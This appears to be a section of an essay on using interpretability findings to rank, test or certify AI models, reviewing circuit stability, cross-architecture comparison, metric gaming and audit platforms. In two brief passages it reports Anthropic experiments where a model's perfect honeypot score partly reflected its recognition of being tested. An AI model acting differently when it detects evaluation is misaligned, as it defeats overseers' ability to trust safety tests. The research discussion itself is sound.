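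One use of interpretability findings is to repair a known fault in a model. This requires falsifiable claims, because a developer needs to know what result would prove the diagnosis wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a system for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that first predicts medical concepts chosen by experts. Its performance improved significantly when experts corrected those intermediate predictions. By contrast, they also cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

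Another use is to detect faulty reasoning behind an acceptable answer. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". Spanish requires a gender here and the English gives none, so the translation is valid, but the model may have assumed that doctors are men. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man", and only one of these implies bias. The researcher would have to test it on sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for reproducibility, meaning that an interpretation should hold across repeated analyses and on new kinds of input. Once the researcher has established what the neuron represents, they could use it to detect bias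 in a single translation, whereas a behavioural test would need many.

The remaining use of interpretability findings is to predict faults that nobody has looked for. If a model's representations of gender and profession overlap, an evaluator could write test sentences that separate the two before any user complains. For this use, an explanation should predict what the model will do in specified conditions. Lee and colleagues do not settle on one measure of overlap, and note that different measures would predict different failures.

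They then judge four families of methods against the standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, as in the X-ray system | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The table omits circuit discovery and activation patching, which provide most of the causal evidence in this field. Each entry also covers a whole family, so a particular finding could do better or worse than its entry. The bracket experiment, for example, used attention patterns to predict which rule a model would follow on new strings.

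### A different circuit from different examples

Ranking models by their internals would require circuits that stay the same when someone repeats the analysis. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can unpredictably change the circuit that the analysis finds. For example, a circuit for recognizing crocodiles may include neurons that respond to the ground if the analysis used photographs of crocodiles on land.

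Their remedy is to run the same discovery method many times on random parts of the dataset. In the experiments on images, they deleted each photo with a probability of 0.6 and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a component if they could be confident that the method selects it more than 95% of the time. They left out components that it consistently rejected and those on which the runs disagreed. If p is the probability of deletion and t is the required level of agreement, the decision on each consistent component is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to survive any

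r = log(1.5 - t) / log(p), rounded down,

additions, deletions or replacements of photos. With t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. To cover five changes at the same level of agreement, they would have to delete about 89% of the photos in each run, which leaves little to work with in a small dataset. With larger datasets, they reached guarantees for up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were smaller and generally changed less when the researchers repeated the search on unusual images. This answers part of the objection, since an evaluator could publish the examples and the discovery method so that others could reproduce the circuit. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so a different discovery method could still find a different circuit. A stable circuit may also be only one of several that fit the evidence, as in the network with two interchangeable nodes.

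One accuracy figure in the results would also be easy to misuse in a ranking. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full model. But Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The 94% does not mean that anyone could extract a better classifier from the model, because the evaluator has to know the right class to choose the circuit.

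### Models without matching parts

Models with different architectures may have no corresponding components to compare. An attention head has no obvious counterpart in a convolutional network, and even transformers can be hard to compare when they tokenize text differently. In MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because these models split numbers into single digits, while Llama represents a two-digit number as one token.

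Researchers can avoid matching components by looking for the same variable in each model. Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry in addition in both Gemma and Llama. At the best layer, the most successful method predicted the result of 46% of swaps in Gemma and 66% in Llama. They had excluded sums that the models got wrong, so errors on the original sums do not explain the difference. Gemma may add without a separate carry, or may represent the carry somewhere the methods did not cover. Neither would make Gemma worse at addition. The percentages compare how well one hypothesis describes the two models, which is not a measure of their quality.

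This objection is much weaker for models that share an architecture and a tokeniser. Measures such as the Circuit Alignment Score partly avoid it by comparing circuits only within each model, though the scores may still mean different things in different architectures.

### Which direction is better?

Most findings about a model's internals can't be ranked from better to worse. For example, a model that detects repeated names in layer 5 is no better or worse than one that does it in layer 7. Even when one finding seems preferable to another, that preference can be misleading. Sparse models with smaller circuits did not predict text better than dense ones, and some of the attention heads that indicated the nesting rule suppressed it. MIB is meant only to compare methods, but it still needs two scores because researchers disagree about what a good circuit should do.

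An evaluator can decide which internal findings count as better by tying them to an outcome. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that takes this approach to olympiad-level mathematics. Contestants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. With access to the model's internals, they judge whether it will still be right after the change. The organisers determine the correct verdict by running the model on the altered problems, so "better" means more robust, whatever mechanism the model uses. The leaderboard ranks the contestants' methods for judging models rather than the models themselves.

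A legal or ethical rule can also determine whether a finding counts for or against a model. If the law forbids a lender to consider an applicant's ethnicity, evidence that the lender's model uses ethnicity counts against the model, even if its predictions are accurate.

### Training for the score

Once an internal score affects a model's ranking, developers have a reason to train for it, and a higher score may then no longer mean a better model. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks for class selectivity, accuracy fell. A developer might also be able to raise a score without further training. Rotating AlexNet's internal representation lowered its count of concept detectors, and a developer could look for a rotation that raises the count without changing the model's answers.

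Benchmarks have this weakness too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites a finding that more than half of one language benchmark appears in popular training datasets. Organisers can keep questions secret, as MIB and the mathematics competition do. Secrecy protects an accuracy score fairly well because a model has to answer the hidden questions correctly. It protects a score based on the model's internals less well, because a rotation or a training penalty can raise that score on every input, including hidden ones. Evaluators would also have to keep the measure itself secret, or check regularly that it still predicts behaviour in newly submitted models.

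### Doubts about the whole programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to much more than rankings. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that scientists understand such systems through large-scale patterns instead of individual parts. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may take a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They suggest that if such a short explanation were complete, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. The explanation would leave things out, including rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

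Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. A pattern that researchers found in one neuron of BERT disappeared on another dataset. At Google DeepMind, a months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components involved in a task, but these explained less of the behaviour when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They conclude that the field's returns have been close to zero and that it should get fewer resources.

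The argument about compression is strong against a general ranking, which would require an account of most of what each model does, but weaker against narrow claims. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a translation model infers gender from profession does not need a complete explanation of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which also reads and changes internal activations but works with patterns across many neurons. Anthropic's later experiments on test recognition, which pushed activations along chosen directions, are closer to this approach than to tracing circuits. So even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about circuits, evaluators could still use other internal evidence.

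### Four possible uses

The objections apply very differently to a general leaderboard, a choice among similar models, a test for one fault, and a diagnostic published alongside a performance score.

Current evidence does not justify a general leaderboard based on model internals. Building one would require comparing unlike architectures, deciding whether a higher or lower value is better for every finding, and keeping the score meaningful when developers train for it. The ranking would also add little, because anyone who can inspect a model's activations can also run the model on test questions.

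Interpretability findings are more promising for choosing among similar models for one task. The models can share an architecture, and "better" can mean more accurate in the intended setting. A developer choosing among its own models has little reason to deceive itself, but a search through many candidates can still select one that scores well because of a flaw in the measure, as happened with the collapsed protein networks. Before it is used, the measure should pass the tests for a selection measure, including a comparison with a few labelled examples.

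Early results from the mathematics competition are weak. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple baselines on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe judged robustness correctly 58% of the time, and a classifier that used the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported variations were 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe's advantage over guessing is uncertain. Evaluators who can generate altered problems can also run the model on them, which is how the organisers get the correct verdicts. Internal evidence would be more useful where altered problems are hard or impossible to write.

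A pass-or-fail check for a named fault needs no ranking, but it does need a threshold that separates models with the fault from models without it. Habibi and colleagues tried such a check on two small models that turn requests into database queries. The request uses different words from the database, so a model has to look up the right column name in a description of the table. One model received these descriptions during training and the other never did. The researchers replaced the column name in the description and required three things:

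1. The model's preference between two answers changes by at least 0.4 logits.
2. Restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, recovers at least 90% of the change.
3. The layer that most often works across the examples also works on this one.

The model trained with descriptions passed the check on 76% of examples, and the other passed on 59%. The share of completely correct queries already separated the two models, at 94.0% and 72.1%. Habibi and colleagues argue that the check reveals a weakness that accuracy does not, but they base this on accuracy for table and column names, which was 99.1% and 93.5%. When the second model received table descriptions in the test, its share of completely correct queries fell to 10.4%, which is much clearer evidence that it could not use them.

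A model that never learned to use descriptions should almost always fail the check, but the requirements may be too lenient to ensure this. The first counts a change in either direction, so a model can pass even if its preference moves towards the wrong answer. The two prompts also differ only in the replaced word, so restoring that word's activation in an early layer comes close to restoring the whole original prompt. Examples that pass the first requirement would then tend to pass the second. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and recommend calibrating them on models with known mechanisms. They also limit their proposal to tasks with a clear intended algorithm, which excludes most open-ended writing.

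If a check were better calibrated, failing it could be a good reason to investigate a model or delay its release. A pass would be weaker evidence, since a fault might operate through a component the check does not examine.

Publishing an internal diagnostic beside a performance score is the easiest use to defend, because the diagnostic does not have to rank models or apply to every architecture. It can qualify a single result, as when Anthropic's experiments showed that a perfect score on the honeypots partly reflected recognition of the test. Readers still need to know which examples, interventions and controls the developer used, and how much the result changes with the random seed. Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for judging a finding: whether its attributions match causal effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it is stable, whether the components are necessary,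 sufficient and specific, and whether people can understand and use it. These criteria do not measure the model's quality, so a finding could meet all five and reveal a serious fault in the model.

### Certifying the findings

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that users in medicine, finance and other high-stakes fields cannot rely on findings that nobody has checked independently. Its main example is the small networks that combine reorderings of a list. Two peer-reviewed studies gave credible-looking but conflicting explanations of these networks. A third study, which produced compact proofs for the networks, found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because the two earlier studies used different methods.

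Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time after publication. Much of this material is now scattered across forums, social media and private messages, and researchers get little credit for it. Participants would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as repeating an analysis on a random network or reporting the cases where an explanation fails. Software would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and people following a claim would get a warning if a later study refuted one of its assumptions.

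One objection to standards is that if a method steers a model well, it may not matter whether the explanation behind it is correct. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "well" and check that the test resembles real use. Another objection is that standards could discourage new ideas in a young field. Lan and colleagues therefore want the guidelines to set minimal requirements and remain open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a finding is correct.

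The proposal would certify claims about models rather than the models themselves. Biologists and medical researchers already have comparable standards for reporting experiments and grading evidence. Lan and colleagues have not yet tested their platform with users, and they leave open who would govern the guidelines and how auditors could verify findings about frontier models that are too large to test exhaustively.
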